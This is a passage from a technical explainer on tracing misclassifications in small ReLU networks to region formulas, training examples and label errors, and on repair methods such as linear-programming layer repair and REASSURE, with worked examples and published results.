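
This comparison is impossible for C because every input in its region gets a score of −0.5, so no positive input there can be classified correctly. The nearest useful comparison is with an input in the neighbouring region where h1 is on. For example, z for h1 is 1 at (1, 2), a correctly classified positive input, and −0.5 at C.

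### How a false negative differs from a false positive

The mathematics is the same for false positives and false negatives, because swapping the names of the two classes reverses the sign of the score and turns one into the other. In practice, the diagnosis differs depending on how the network classifies an input when its last hidden layer is off. In the example network, the output bias of −0.5 makes that classification "negative", so a false positive needs at least one active path that raised the score. The diagnosis can start with the largest such path, and should also cover suppressing units that stayed off, such as h2 at A. In a network with a positive output bias, a false positive could arise with every unit off.

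A false negative can occur without an active path, so a useful check is to remove the negative contributions from the last hidden layer and recompute the score. B's score rises to 3, so suppression caused the miss. C's score stays at −0.5 because it had no negative contributions to remove. An input of (1, 1.25) would be a third kind of miss if its label were positive. For that input, h1 is on and the hidden layer makes no negative contributions, but h1 adds only 0.25, which is too little to outweigh the output bias.

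In deeper networks, a unit may be inactive because an earlier unit suppressed it. In the network of Lim and colleagues, where v = max(0, u1 − u2 + 2) and the score is v − 1, the input (4, 4) gives u1 = 0 and u2 = 4. The z of v is −2, so v is off and the score is −1. No paths are active, so if the label were positive, the miss would look like C. But the calculation inside v shows that u2 caused the miss.

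With several classes, each error is a false negative for the correct class and a false positive for the predicted one. As explained earlier, only the difference between the two classes' outputs has a clear meaning, so we can't clearly say whether the predicted class's output was too high or the correct class's too low.

### Re3 on five datasets

The most detailed test of the region-based steps comes from Barua and colleagues, who applied Re3 to five tabular datasets: 150 iris flowers, 210 wheat kernels, 31,991 phone-sensor readings from people standing or walking, 253,680 responses to a diabetes survey, and 4,601 emails. They trained three networks on 80% of each dataset, with hidden layers of 8 units, 8 and 4 units, or 16, 8 and 4 units. All the networks had a test accuracy above 80%. The table shows how many regions contained data:

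| Data | Training regions, 8 units | Training regions, 8 + 4 units | Training regions, 16 + 8 + 4 units | Test regions, 16 + 8 + 4 units | Test regions with no training input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | 12 | 17 | 35 | 11 | 2 (18%) |
| Wheat | 26 | 33 | 52 | 25 | 8 (32%) |
| Phone sensors | 66 | 116 | 1,226 | 722 | 86 (12%) |
| Diabetes | 14 | 30 | 1,456 | 1,035 | 77 (7%) |
| Spam | 195 | 357 | 1,981 | 507 | 235 (46%) |

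In the largest spam network, 235 of the 507 regions reached by test emails contained no training emails. Each of those regions holds at least one test email, so at least a quarter of the roughly 920 test emails were in regions without training emails. With a single hidden layer, only 6 of 139 test regions had no training emails. Barua and colleagues treat the overlap between training and test regions as a sign of how well a network generalises, but the overlap also depends on the amount of data. The diabetes network had over 200,000 training examples, which helps explain why so few of its test regions contained none.

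The formula for a region without training inputs warrants caution. But the lack of training inputs explains an error only if errors are more common in such regions, and Barua and colleagues report no separate error rate for them. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021) treats each region's formula as a separate function and, as its title indicates, links accuracy to the density of training data around an input. Someone diagnosing a spam filter could check whether errors are more common in regions without training inputs by comparing the share of misclassified emails that fall in them with the share of correctly classified emails that do.

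### Two misclassified flowers

Barua and colleagues examined individual errors in the iris network with two hidden layers. In the network's largest region, 90% of the flowers were virginica, and in the next largest, 83% were versicolor. Given the 30 test flowers and the share in each region, these percentages correspond to one flower of another species out of ten in the first region and one out of six in the second.

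For the correctly classified flowers in the virginica region, petal length and width contributed most. One flower in that region was misclassified as virginica, and Barua and colleagues say its classification relied on sepal features instead of petal features. They describe the same problem for a flower misclassified as versicolor in the second region.

The network applies the same weights to every flower in a region, so the difference must have come from these flowers' measurements. The features were standardised, so a petal of average size contributes almost nothing. These flowers may therefore have been classified mainly by their sepals. To confirm this, one would have to test whether the sepal measurements forced the answer, or whether changing them would have corrected it. Barua and colleagues report neither test.

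A mixed region isn't necessarily a sign of error either. In the iris network with three hidden layers, one region had five flowers and a purity of only 60%. A network can still classify every point in such a region correctly, because the decision boundary can run through it, as it does through A's.

Re3 also draws diagrams of the paths through a network. For one flower that the network with two hidden layers classified as virginica, petal width fed strongly into three first-layer units, which fed into a single second-layer unit. Each link's thickness is the absolute value of the product of its weight and the incoming value, so it doesn't show whether the link raises or lowers the input to the next unit. At B, the links from h1 and h2 to the output would have thicknesses of 3.5 and 5, although one raised the score and the other lowered it.

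### Stability and safe distances

To test stability, Barua and colleagues explained 15 test inputs from each dataset 50 times with different random seeds, using the networks with three hidden layers. They measured how well the feature rankings agreed between runs and how often the top feature changed:

| Data | LIME: rank correlation | LIME: changes of top feature | SHAP: rank correlation | SHAP: changes of top feature |
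| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | 0.68 | 302 | 0.94 | 60 |
| Wheat | 0.67 | 276 | 0.92 | 84 |
| Phone sensors | 0.67 | 233 | 0.81 | 108 |
| Diabetes | 0.73 | 390 | 0.72 | 160 |
| Spam | 0.09 | 648 | 0.51 | 419 |

Re3 had a correlation of 1 and no changes between runs on every dataset, which was guaranteed because it is a deterministic calculation on fixed weights. Any deterministic method would score the same, even one that ranked the features alphabetically. The informative result is the sampling methods' instability on spam. LIME's rankings there had almost nothing in common from one run to the next, so someone using it to explain a misclassified email could get a different main cause each time.

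Barua and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked features were significantly more important than the bottom-ranked ones. The test provides little evidence of whether the ranking is right, because sorting features by importance already puts the larger values at the top.

They calculate safe distances for what-if changes by dividing each unit's |z| by the length of its incoming weights, which gives a distance between inputs only in the first hidden layer. By this measure, 26.7% of the iris test flowers could move by 0.5 without leaving their region in the network with one hidden layer, 23.3% with two and 6.7% with three. Only the first figure is reliable, so these results don't establish how quickly regions shrink with depth.

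### When every input has its own region

On images, comparisons within a region are rarely possible. Barua and colleagues ran plain networks on handwritten digits and found between 9,921 and 9,996 regions, nearly one for each of the 10,000 images in the standard test set. Pictures of clothing occupied between 4,220 and 8,678 regions. The digit networks must have been larger than the smallest tabular ones, since eight units allow only 256 activation patterns.

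*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, cites several papers for the observation that in a sufficiently expressive network, each training input typically has a region to itself. It is therefore not unusual for a misclassified digit to share its region with no training image, and this explains almost nothing about why the network got it wrong.

Barua and colleagues reduced the number of digit regions to between 3,227 and 6,623 by using convolutional layers to extract 128 features from the images and applying Re3 only to the later layers. The resulting contributions are those of the extracted features, so someone explaining an error in terms of pixels would still have to work back through the convolutional layers.

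Another option is to compare the error with correct inputs that have similar activation patterns. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) treats the pattern as a code for the input, and the survey reports that simple machine-learning algorithms can use these codes as features. The pattern at C differs from that of the correct positive at (1, 2) only in h1, the unit responsible for the miss. Inputs with different patterns have different formulas, so comparing their path values is better than applying one formula to both.

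### Explanation size as a warning sign

The diagnoses above start from an input already known to be misclassified. Wu and colleagues tested whether the size of a sufficient reason from VeriX+ could flag errors when the right label is unknown. On their fully connected digit network, the reasons averaged 177 pixels for correctly classified digits and 399 for misclassified ones. After adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading images to the training data, the averages fell to 128 and 311.

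Wu and colleagues then took 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions from each of two datasets, digits and traffic signs. They compared explanation size with the usual warning sign of an error, the network's confidence (its highest class probability). Their measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a signal ranks a random error as more suspicious than a random correct prediction. They describe explanation size as competitive with confidence on both datasets.

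A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on both confidence and explanation size correctly separated errors from correct answers for 82% of the digits and 73% of the traffic signs held out for testing. Guessing would give 50%. No such accuracy is reported for confidence alone, so it's unclear how much explanation size added.

The balanced test also makes the detector look more useful than it would be in practice. The fully connected network misclassifies only about 6% of digits. If the detector correctly identified 82% of the errors and 82% of the correct answers, fewer than one in four of the digits it flagged would be errors.

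A small margin between the top two classes probably accounts for part of the result. It lowers the network's confidence and also lets fewer pixels vary without changing the prediction, which makes the explanation larger. Confidence and explanation size would then partly measure the same thing, but confidence needs no computation beyond the forward pass, while VeriX+ took an average of 28 seconds per digit on the fully connected network.

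### Case studies

Few published studies seem to have used exact explanations to diagnose actual errors. A medical audit by Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, comes close. They converted each feature in breast-tumour and heart-disease data to yes or no, then computed sufficient reasons for a single-layer neural network and two linear classifiers.

Their audit examines critical cases, patients whose symptoms should be enough for a positive diagnosis. It first looks for critical cases that the model classifies as negative. For those classified as positive, it checks whether the classification has a sufficient reason that leaves out the critical symptoms. If it does, the model may have been right for the wrong reason, a problem that accuracy figures do not show.

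None of the three models misclassified a critical case, which isn't surprising because Sonna and Grastien had no clinicians to define the critical symptoms and instead looked for combinations of symptoms that never occurred with a negative label in the training data. On the tumour data, even the best-aligned model relied on the critical symptoms in only about 14% of critical cases, and the neural network did worse. On the heart data, the neural network did not rely on the critical symptoms in about 14% of critical cases.

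The tumour labels also seem to be reversed. The paper counts 357 positive diagnoses among 569 tumours, but the dataset contains 357 benign tumours and 212 malignant ones. A reversal would also explain why the supposed critical symptoms are low texture and few concave points, which fit benign tumours. If "positive" means benign, a cancer the network missed would count as a false positive. The heart labels may be reversed as well, since the original data have 139 patients with heart disease and the paper counts 165. The sufficient reasons would still explain the models' answers exactly, but if the labels are reversed, the medical interpretation is backwards.

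*Formal Abductive Explanations for Navigating Mental Health Help-Seeking and Diversity* (2026) uses a similar network to predict whether technology workers will seek mental-health treatment. The network was right for 74% of 1,257 people, and the reported results imply about 170 false positives and 150 false negatives. In the worked example, the network predicts that a person will seek treatment, and eight of that person's answers are enough to force the prediction. These include having a family history of mental illness, knowing about the benefits on offer, and not knowing how to seek help at work.

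The calculation is the same whether or not that person sought treatment. If the prediction was wrong, an investigator could find everyone else who gave the same eight answers and count how many of those predictions were also wrong.

In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) diagnosed errors in a much larger network that labels cancer pathology reports and can decline to answer. They grouped about 13,000 aggregated explanations of individual predictions and identified four sources of error: overlapping classes, wrong labels, missing information and conflicting evidence. They covered far more errors than the studies that used exact explanations, but their own explanations didn't describe the network's calculation exactly.

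Diallo and colleagues also used approximations in their security example, in which a network misclassified an attack as harmless traffic. Exact methods could be applied to small networks for security or fault detection, but there is little evidence that they help with real errors in those areas.

### Do explanations help people find errors?

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* with a model that predicts bicycle rentals. The model adds up a contribution from each feature, so plots of the contributions show how it actually works, though it isn't a neural network. The researchers trained it on too little data, which gave it visible faults, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

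The 42 participants saw the plots and practised on 16 cases with feedback. They then tried to identify the range of a feature where the model was most wrong, and were right about 33% of the time, against 17% for guessing. Their own rental predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, compared with 121 for the model. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a page of written guidance did.

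The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show that the plots helped. Participants knew that the model was flawed and had seen some of its mistakes, and most people know that strong wind discourages cycling. Even with these advantages, they missed about two thirds of the faults.

*Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared two kinds of explanation by asking non-experts to judge whether predictions were right. Those shown similar examples chosen using important features were better at telling errors from correct predictions. The difference was statistically significant but modest.

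Explanations can also make errors harder to notice. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews studies in which rules and examples made people rely more on predictions, including wrong ones. In experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting an image classifier's answers. An exact explanation of a false positive could also persuade people to trust the wrong answer, because it accurately describes how the network reached it.

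It's also unclear how much exactness matters to people reading an explanation. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs with highlighted sections that supposedly determined a simulated AI's answers. The highlighting overlapped with the true section by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers on 20 new graphs.

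People in the 70% and 55% groups predicted less accurately than those who saw fully correct highlighting. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether small inaccuracies are harmless. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants did much better than chance. When asked what pattern the AI had used, some of those who predicted the answers well named the wrong one.

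## Where did the error come from, and can it be repaired?

At A, x2 adds 3 points to the score because its weight in the region formula is 1. The formula doesn't show why that weight is 1 rather than 0.25. In a trained network, the weights result from the training examples, their labels, the starting weights and the training procedure, and different combinations of these can produce the same weights. Tracing an error to its source therefore requires evidence from outside the network.

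### Four possible origins

If the example network had been trained, A could have become a false positive in at least four ways:

| Possible origin | Evidence needed | What one would expect to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong label | Fresh labels from several people | Most of them call A positive |
| Overlapping classes | Labels for many inputs with nearly the same features | A mixture of positives and negatives around (1, 3) |
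| Missing or skewed training data | The training set and a sample of inputs from actual use | Few negatives near (1, 3) in training, but more in use |
| Poor fit | The training set and other networks trained on it | Plenty of negatives near (1, 3), which another network gets right |

These can occur together. For instance, A's own label may be right while wrong labels on similar training examples pushed the weights in the wrong direction.

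Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. A program flagged suspicious examples by comparing their labels with the predictions of a model that hadn't been trained on them. Five crowd workers then judged whether each flagged example showed the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. For two very large datasets, the workers judged only a sample. The researchers counted a label as wrong unless at least three workers chose it. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, with estimates ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for doodles.

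A model's disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. Only 15 of the 100 digits the program flagged were mislabelled. One of Wu and colleagues' networks misclassifies about 6% of digits, which would be about 600 errors on the full test set of 10,000, so those 15 labels could explain at most one error in 40. They could explain up to half the errors of a network with a 0.3% error rate. The true number of wrong labels may be higher, since people checked only the flagged digits.

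Wrong labels are also more common among images that models get wrong, according to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026). *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that test sets derived from the image collection ImageNet have 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's rate of label errors. Automated checks don't reliably catch these errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, two automated judges together found about two thirds of the wrong labels a human annotator identified in some image sets, but almost none in another.

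Correcting labels can reveal errors as well as remove them. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a benchmark of questions about whether particular objects appear in an image. The number of false positives almost doubled for most models on one subset, but fell on another.

The crowd workers' answers also help separate wrong labels from ambiguous inputs. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues counted as wrong, 1,428 had a clear replacement. Most workers saw both classes in 597 of the other images and neither class in 293, and there was no majority answer for the remaining 598.

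When classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes errors. If a fraction η of the inputs with the same feature values is positive, the best prediction is the more common class, which is wrong for a fraction min(η, 1 − η) of them. Averaging this over all inputs gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve with those features. If 70% of inputs at (1, 3) were positive, "positive" would be the best prediction there, and A would belong to the other 30%. Only an additional feature could separate the two groups.

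One way to estimate the overlap is to ask many people to label each input and record how often they choose each class. These estimates can be too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes one that put the lowest possible error above the error rate a real classifier had achieved. According to the paper, annotators who see only shrunken images are less certain than those who see the originals, which makes the classes seem to overlap more than they do.

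Telling whether an error comes from missing data or a poor fit usually requires retraining. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) describes a digit classifier that was right on 96.5% of ordinary digits but only about 20% of digits covered in artificial fog. The likely cause is a lack of foggy training images, which one could test by adding some and retraining. In the ten-parameter AlgoZoo model described earlier, by contrast, a simple rule determines the labels and anyone can generate more data, so the model's rare errors probably come from how it was trained or from its tiny size.

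### Tracing an answer to training examples

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps. At each step, it calculates the weight change that would reduce the error on each training example, then applies the sum of these changes. The total change in the weights can therefore be divided among the training examples, and so can the resulting change in the network's output.

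*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) used this to write a prediction as a sum over training examples, but the result is exact only for infinitely small steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, made it exact for steps of ordinary size:

f(x) = b + Σₛ Σᵢ aᵢₛ · ∫₀¹ ∇f(x; wₛ(t)) · ∇f(xᵢ; wₛ) dt

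Here s indexes the training steps, i indexes the training examples, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. During each step, wₛ(t) moves in a straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The number aᵢₛ measures how strongly example i pushed its own output up or down, and b is the output before training. The integral, called the exact path kernel, measures how much a push on example i also moves the output for x.

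Suppose we trained only the output layer of the example network. The gradient for any input would then be (h1, h2, 1). At A this is (2, 0, 1), so the kernel between A and a training example is 2·h1 + 1, where h1 is the training example's value. The kernel is 8 for the positive input (3, 2.5) and 1.5 for the negative input (0.5, 1.75). If training pushed the positive example's score up and the negative example's score down with equal strength, the first push would raise A's score more than five times as much as the second would lower it. A could become a false positive this way even if every training label were right.

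The method requires a complete record of the training run, including the weights at every step, so it can't be applied to a trained network if that record wasn't kept. The network must also start with the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues arranged by setting the last layer's weights to 0. They proved the result for plain gradient descent and say that it extends to variants that use part of the data at each step.

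It also takes a lot of computation. Bell and colleagues approximated each integral with 100 points on a small artificial problem and reproduced the network's output to machine precision. For handwritten digits, they used 200 points, and a single point gave a poor match. With 200 points per training step, 1,000 steps and 60,000 training images, explaining one answer would take 200,000 gradients for the misclassified image and 60 million for the training images.

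The total is exact, but its division among the examples isn't unique. Bell and colleagues note that changing the weights one at a time during each step, instead of moving in a straight line, gives the same prediction but can give individual examples different shares. They also found that most contributions reflected a general change in the network's internal representation, so a few examples may not account for the error.

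Even if a training example contributed heavily to a wrong answer, the network might have given the same answer without it, because removing the example would have changed every later training step.

### Searching for a different training set

In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) test such changes directly by retraining. Their method looks for a few training labels that, if flipped, would change the prediction for one chosen input. They designed it to check whether biased labels had affected a decision, but it could also be used on a misclassified input.

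Trying every combination of labels would take far too long, so the method ranks the training examples in two ways. It fits a linear regression, whose prediction for the chosen input is a weighted sum of the training labels. It then ranks the examples by the size of their weights. The second ranking is by how closely each example's activation pattern matches that of the chosen input, giving more importance to units near the output. The method averages the two scores, flips the label of the top-ranked example and retrains. If the prediction doesn't change, it flips more labels, up to about 0.1% of the training set.

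Kim and colleagues tested over 1,100 inputs from seven datasets. On the three smallest, they allowed only one label flip and checked every candidate. A suitable flip existed for 65 inputs, and their method found one for 61 of these while trying about a tenth of the candidates. Choosing labels at random succeeded for 31, and choosing the nearest training examples for 28. On the four larger datasets, the method changed the prediction for 9% to 22% of inputs, compared with 2.5% to 7.5% for the two simpler approaches.

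On the larger datasets, the search took an average of between 15 seconds and just over three minutes per input. Kim and colleagues also tried influence functions, an established way to estimate the effect of each training example. On one of the small datasets, they took from just under an hour to about 70 hours per input, not counting retraining.

If the search finds label flips that change the prediction, the prediction depended on those labels, but they may still be correct. The search can also miss flips that would have worked. The regression ranking, as published, ignores the sign of each weight, so flipping a label near the top may push the prediction further in its original direction. Retraining a few times on the original data with different starting weights would be a sensible check before blaming particular labels, since a prediction close to the decision boundary might change without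 any flips.

### Why a small repair can cause new errors

Repair means changing the network so that it classifies known errors correctly. Whether this is a good idea depends on where the error came from. If A's label is wrong, a successful repair makes a correct answer wrong. If the classes overlap, correcting A may cause errors on similar positive inputs.

The simplest way to correct A is to lower the output weight of h1 from 1 to 0.25. Here is the effect on A, B and the three correctly classified inputs used earlier:

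| Input | Label | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (1, 3) | negative | 1.5 | 0 |
| B (4, 1.5) | positive | −2 | −4.625 |
| (0.5, 1.75) | negative | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| (1, 2) | positive | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| (3, 2.5) | positive | 2 | −0.625 |

A is now correct, but B is further from a positive answer and there are two new false negatives.

No other change to the output layer can correct A without causing an error on (0.5, 1.75) or (1, 2). h2 is off at all three inputs, so their scores are a straight-line function of h1, which is 0.25 at (0.5, 1.75), 1 at (1, 2) and 2 at A. The labels in that order are negative, positive and negative, and a straight line can't go from negative to positive and back again.

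### Finding the smallest change to the weights

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) uses a verifier to find the smallest repair. A verifier normally searches for an input while the weights stay fixed, but here it searches for changes to one layer's weights while the misclassified input stays fixed. It checks whether changes of at most δ can produce the required answer, and a binary search finds the smallest δ that works.

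As with counterfactuals, the smallest repair depends on how one measures size. If size means the total change, the smallest repair to the output layer that corrects A lowers the output weight of h1 by 0.75. If size means the largest single change, the smallest repair to that layer lowers the same weight and the output bias by 0.5 each.

Goldberger and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with 150 hidden units. Its creators had trained it to give unusual answers to 100 images, called watermarks, so that they could later prove the network was theirs. The researchers changed these answers by altering only the weights of the output layer. Even minimal changes to the weights could alter many of the network's other answers. Changing a single watermark answer reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 97% to an average of 87% when the researchers minimised the largest change to any single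 weight, and to 94% when they minimised the total change. In the worst case with the second measure, accuracy fell to 56%. Changing five answers reduced the averages to 59% and 86%, respectively.

They also tried to make an aircraft collision-avoidance network satisfy a safety rule for every relevant input. They repeatedly corrected the known violations and used the verifier to look for another, but stopped after several days without a proof that the rule held. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (Refaeli and Katz, 2021) extended the approach to changes in several layers.

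*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* analyses how hard it is to decide whether changing at most k parameters can make a network meet a requirement for every input in a given set. If the new values must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, the class that also contains the search for a small sufficient reason. The paper conjectures that this repair problem is among the hardest in that class.

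### Repairing one layer with linear programming

Changing a weight in a hidden layer changes the region formulas, but it can also switch units on or off for some inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by making two copies of the network. The first copy keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The second uses that activation pattern to compute the output, and the repair changes only this copy's weights. Each input's activation pattern stays fixed, so the output is linear in the weights of any single layer. A linear program can then find the smallest repair to that layer or prove that no repair to that layer exists.

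In the example network, let Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3 be the changes to h1's weight for x1, its weight for x2 and its bias. Correcting A while keeping the three correct answers requires:

- A: 1.5 + Δ1 + 3·Δ2 + Δ3 ≤ 0
- (0.5, 1.75): −0.25 + 0.5·Δ1 + 1.75·Δ2 + Δ3 ≤ 0
- (1, 2): 0.5 + Δ1 + 2·Δ2 + Δ3 > 0
- (3, 2.5): 2 + 3·Δ1 + 2.5·Δ2 + Δ3 > 0

One solution, though not the smallest, is Δ1 = 3, Δ2 = −1.5 and Δ3 = 0. It also happens to correct B, whose score rises to 7.75. But it changes answers at points the constraints don't cover. The score at (0.5, 4), for instance, falls from 2 to −2.5, and we can't tell whether that is an improvement because the point has no label.

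Separating the copies can also make the output jump. After this repair, the score at (1, 1) is −0.5, but just beyond that point, where the original h1 switches on, it is about 1. (In this case, the same weights would also work in an ordinary network, without the jump.)

Sotoudeh and Thakur tested their method on an image classifier with about 728,000 parameters, which was right on only 18.6% of a set of unusually difficult photographs. When correcting up to 400 photographs, they found a solution in each of the ten layers they tried. With all 752, they found one in seven layers, proved that none existed in two, and ran out of time on the other. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points when they repaired whichever layer did least harm, and by much more when they repaired some of the early layers. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the new examples, lowered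 it by 8.2 to 15.4 points.

The method can also guarantee the right answer for infinitely many inputs. For the foggy digits, Sotoudeh and Thakur required the right answer at every point on the straight line between a clear digit and its foggy version. Each line divides into pieces on which the network is linear, so constraining the ends of each piece is enough. With 100 such lines, repairing the last layer raised accuracy on a separate set of foggy digits from 19.5% to 65.5%, while accuracy on clear digits fell by 5.9 points. One fine-tuning setting did better on both, reaching 79.5% on foggy digits and losing 3.2 points on clear ones. But another setting lost 31.4 points, and neither guaranteed the right answer at points between its training images.

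The results for an aircraft network were better. The repair took 21 seconds and guaranteed that the network would follow a safety rule on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space. It also corrected 94.7% of 5,466 other violations. On 5,466 inputs that the network had handled correctly, the repair caused no errors, while fine-tuning caused 650.

### Patching a single region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) adds a small patch network and leaves the original network unchanged. Its method, REASSURE, finds the linear region that contains the error and uses a linear program to choose the smallest linear correction for that region. A second component acts as a switch that outputs 1 inside the region and falls quickly, but without a jump, to 0 outside it. This confines the correction to the region and a thin strip around it,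 and keeps the repaired network continuous.

Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y = max(0, x1 + 2·x2 − 1) + max(0, 2·x1 − x2),

which is supposed to stay between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. The formula in that region is 3·x1 + x2 − 1, and the patch adds −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2. This lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.7 and keeps it at or below 2 throughout the region. It breaks the lower limit, though: at the region's corner (0.2, 0.4), the output falls from 0 to −0.3.

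For a classification error, REASSURE requires the whole region to get the corrected answer. This would be a poor way to repair A, because the patch would make A's whole region negative. That region covers 44% of the example network's domain and includes (1, 2), which is correctly classified as positive. For images, each region tends to contain only one image from the dataset, so a patch does little harm but also corrects little else.

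This is visible in Fu and Li's results for a digit classifier with an original test accuracy of 98.0%. All four methods corrected every digit they were asked to repair:

| Digits repaired | REASSURE | Retraining | Sotoudeh and Thakur | Fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| 50 | 98.5% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 67.0% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 96.1% | 81.9% |

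The repaired digits came from the test set. Correcting 100 of its 10,000 images adds exactly one percentage point to accuracy, so REASSURE's gains match what correcting only those images would produce.

REASSURE changed networks' answers with almost no loss of accuracy. It changed the answers to all 100 of Goldberger and colleagues' watermarks while accuracy stayed at 96.8%, whereas their minimal weight changes reduced it to 5.1%. In a simplified aircraft network, REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches would add about 5,700 to a network that started with about 3,000.

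More recent methods apply similar ideas to other problems. *PRUNE* (2025) uses patches to make a network forget particular training data. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Ma, Xuan and colleagues repair networks that treat similar people differently, and report guarantees covering up to 95.9% of a full dataset and 93.2% of the entire input space.

### Do repairs help with new inputs?

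*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 repair methods on five image classifiers. The methods were tested on different images from those used for the repairs, so a method couldn't score well just by correcting the errors it had been given. Of 63 combinations of method and network, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the errors in the test set without lowering overall accuracy. Ten of those 11 used methods that retrain or fine-tune the whole network.

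The comparison included REASSURE and a restricted version of Refaeli and Katz's tool, which You and colleagues group together as layer-level methods:

| Type of method | Test errors corrected | Test inputs newly misclassified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole network | 14.8% | 1.9% |
| Single layer or patch | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| Selected units | 7.3% | 1.7% |

One column gives a percentage of the errors and the other a percentage of all inputs. In a network that misclassifies 2% of its inputs, correcting 6% of the errors raises accuracy by only 0.12 percentage points, while newly misclassifying 0.9% of all inputs lowers it by 0.9 points.

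Repairs worked best on small networks. On a small digit classifier, a method called Apricot corrected over 70% of the test errors and newly misclassified 0.4% of the inputs. Apricot trains 20 other networks on different parts of the training data and uses them to adjust the original weights. This took almost 14 hours, while REASSURE took 13 seconds on the same classifier.

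## Does explaining each error amount to understanding the network?

An exact explanation of A shows why the example network answers "positive" at (1, 3), but not which other inputs the network gets wrong. Explaining B, C and any further errors would still cover only those that someone had already found. A global account would predict all the network's errors, including those nobody has seen.

Such an account needs a description of the network's answer on every input and a rule for the right label. For the example network, the two inequalities given earlier provide the description, but we have no rule because only a few of the inputs have labels. Most real datasets also lack such a rule. The AlgZoo models have one, so they are a good test of how far anyone can get with a global account.

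### A complete account of ten parameters

The ten-parameter AlgZoo model reads two numbers, x and then y, and picks the second-largest, which here is just the smaller one. To analyse it, ARC first rescaled the two hidden units so that their input weights became +1 and −1, which doesn't affect the answers. After reading x, the units hold max(0, x) and max(0, −x). After reading y, they hold

u = max(0, y − a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x))

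v = max(0, −y + c·max(0, x) − d·max(0, −x)),

where a and d are positive and at most 1, and b and c are at least 1. The score is s·v − r·u, with r and s both positive, and the network picks y if the score is above 0. So the score should be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger.

The sign of x and the states of u and v divide the plane into six regions:

| Sign of x | Region | Units on | Score |
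| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive | y below a·x | v | s·(c·x − y) |
| positive | y between a·x and c·x | u and v | (r·a + s·c)·x − (r + s)·y |
| positive | y above c·x | u | r·(a·x − y) |
| negative | y above d·x | u | r·(b·x − y) |
| negative | y between b·x and d·x | u and v | (r·b + s·d)·x − (r + s)·y |
| negative | y below b·x | v | s·(d·x − y) |

When only one unit is on, the answer is always right. In the first row, for example, y is below a·x, so it is also below x and c·x, and the score is correctly positive. Errors can occur only in the two regions where both units are on, which contain the line x = y.

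In each of those regions the score has the form p·x − q·y, and ARC found that p and q agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹). If they were equal, the network would never be wrong. Because they differ, the score is 0 on a line slightly tilted from x = y, and the network is wrong about every input between the two lines. For example, if p is 1 and q is 1.0005, the score at (1, 0.9998) is about −0.0003, so the network picks x, although y is smaller.

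The angle between the two lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The lines form two such wedges, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, which together take up about 1/2,048 of a radian out of the 2π in a full circle. ARC draws both numbers from a standard normal distribution, which makes every direction from (0, 0) equally likely. The error rate is therefore about 1 in 2π·2,048, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

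A million random pairs would contain about 78 errors. Exact explanations of each one would use only two region formulas between them and wouldn't rule out errors elsewhere. The six-region account does rule them out, and it also led ARC to a version that is always right. Setting a, b, c and d to 1 and making r equal to s makes the score proportional to x − y, which corrects every error without anyone having to find them first.

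### Two standards for a full account

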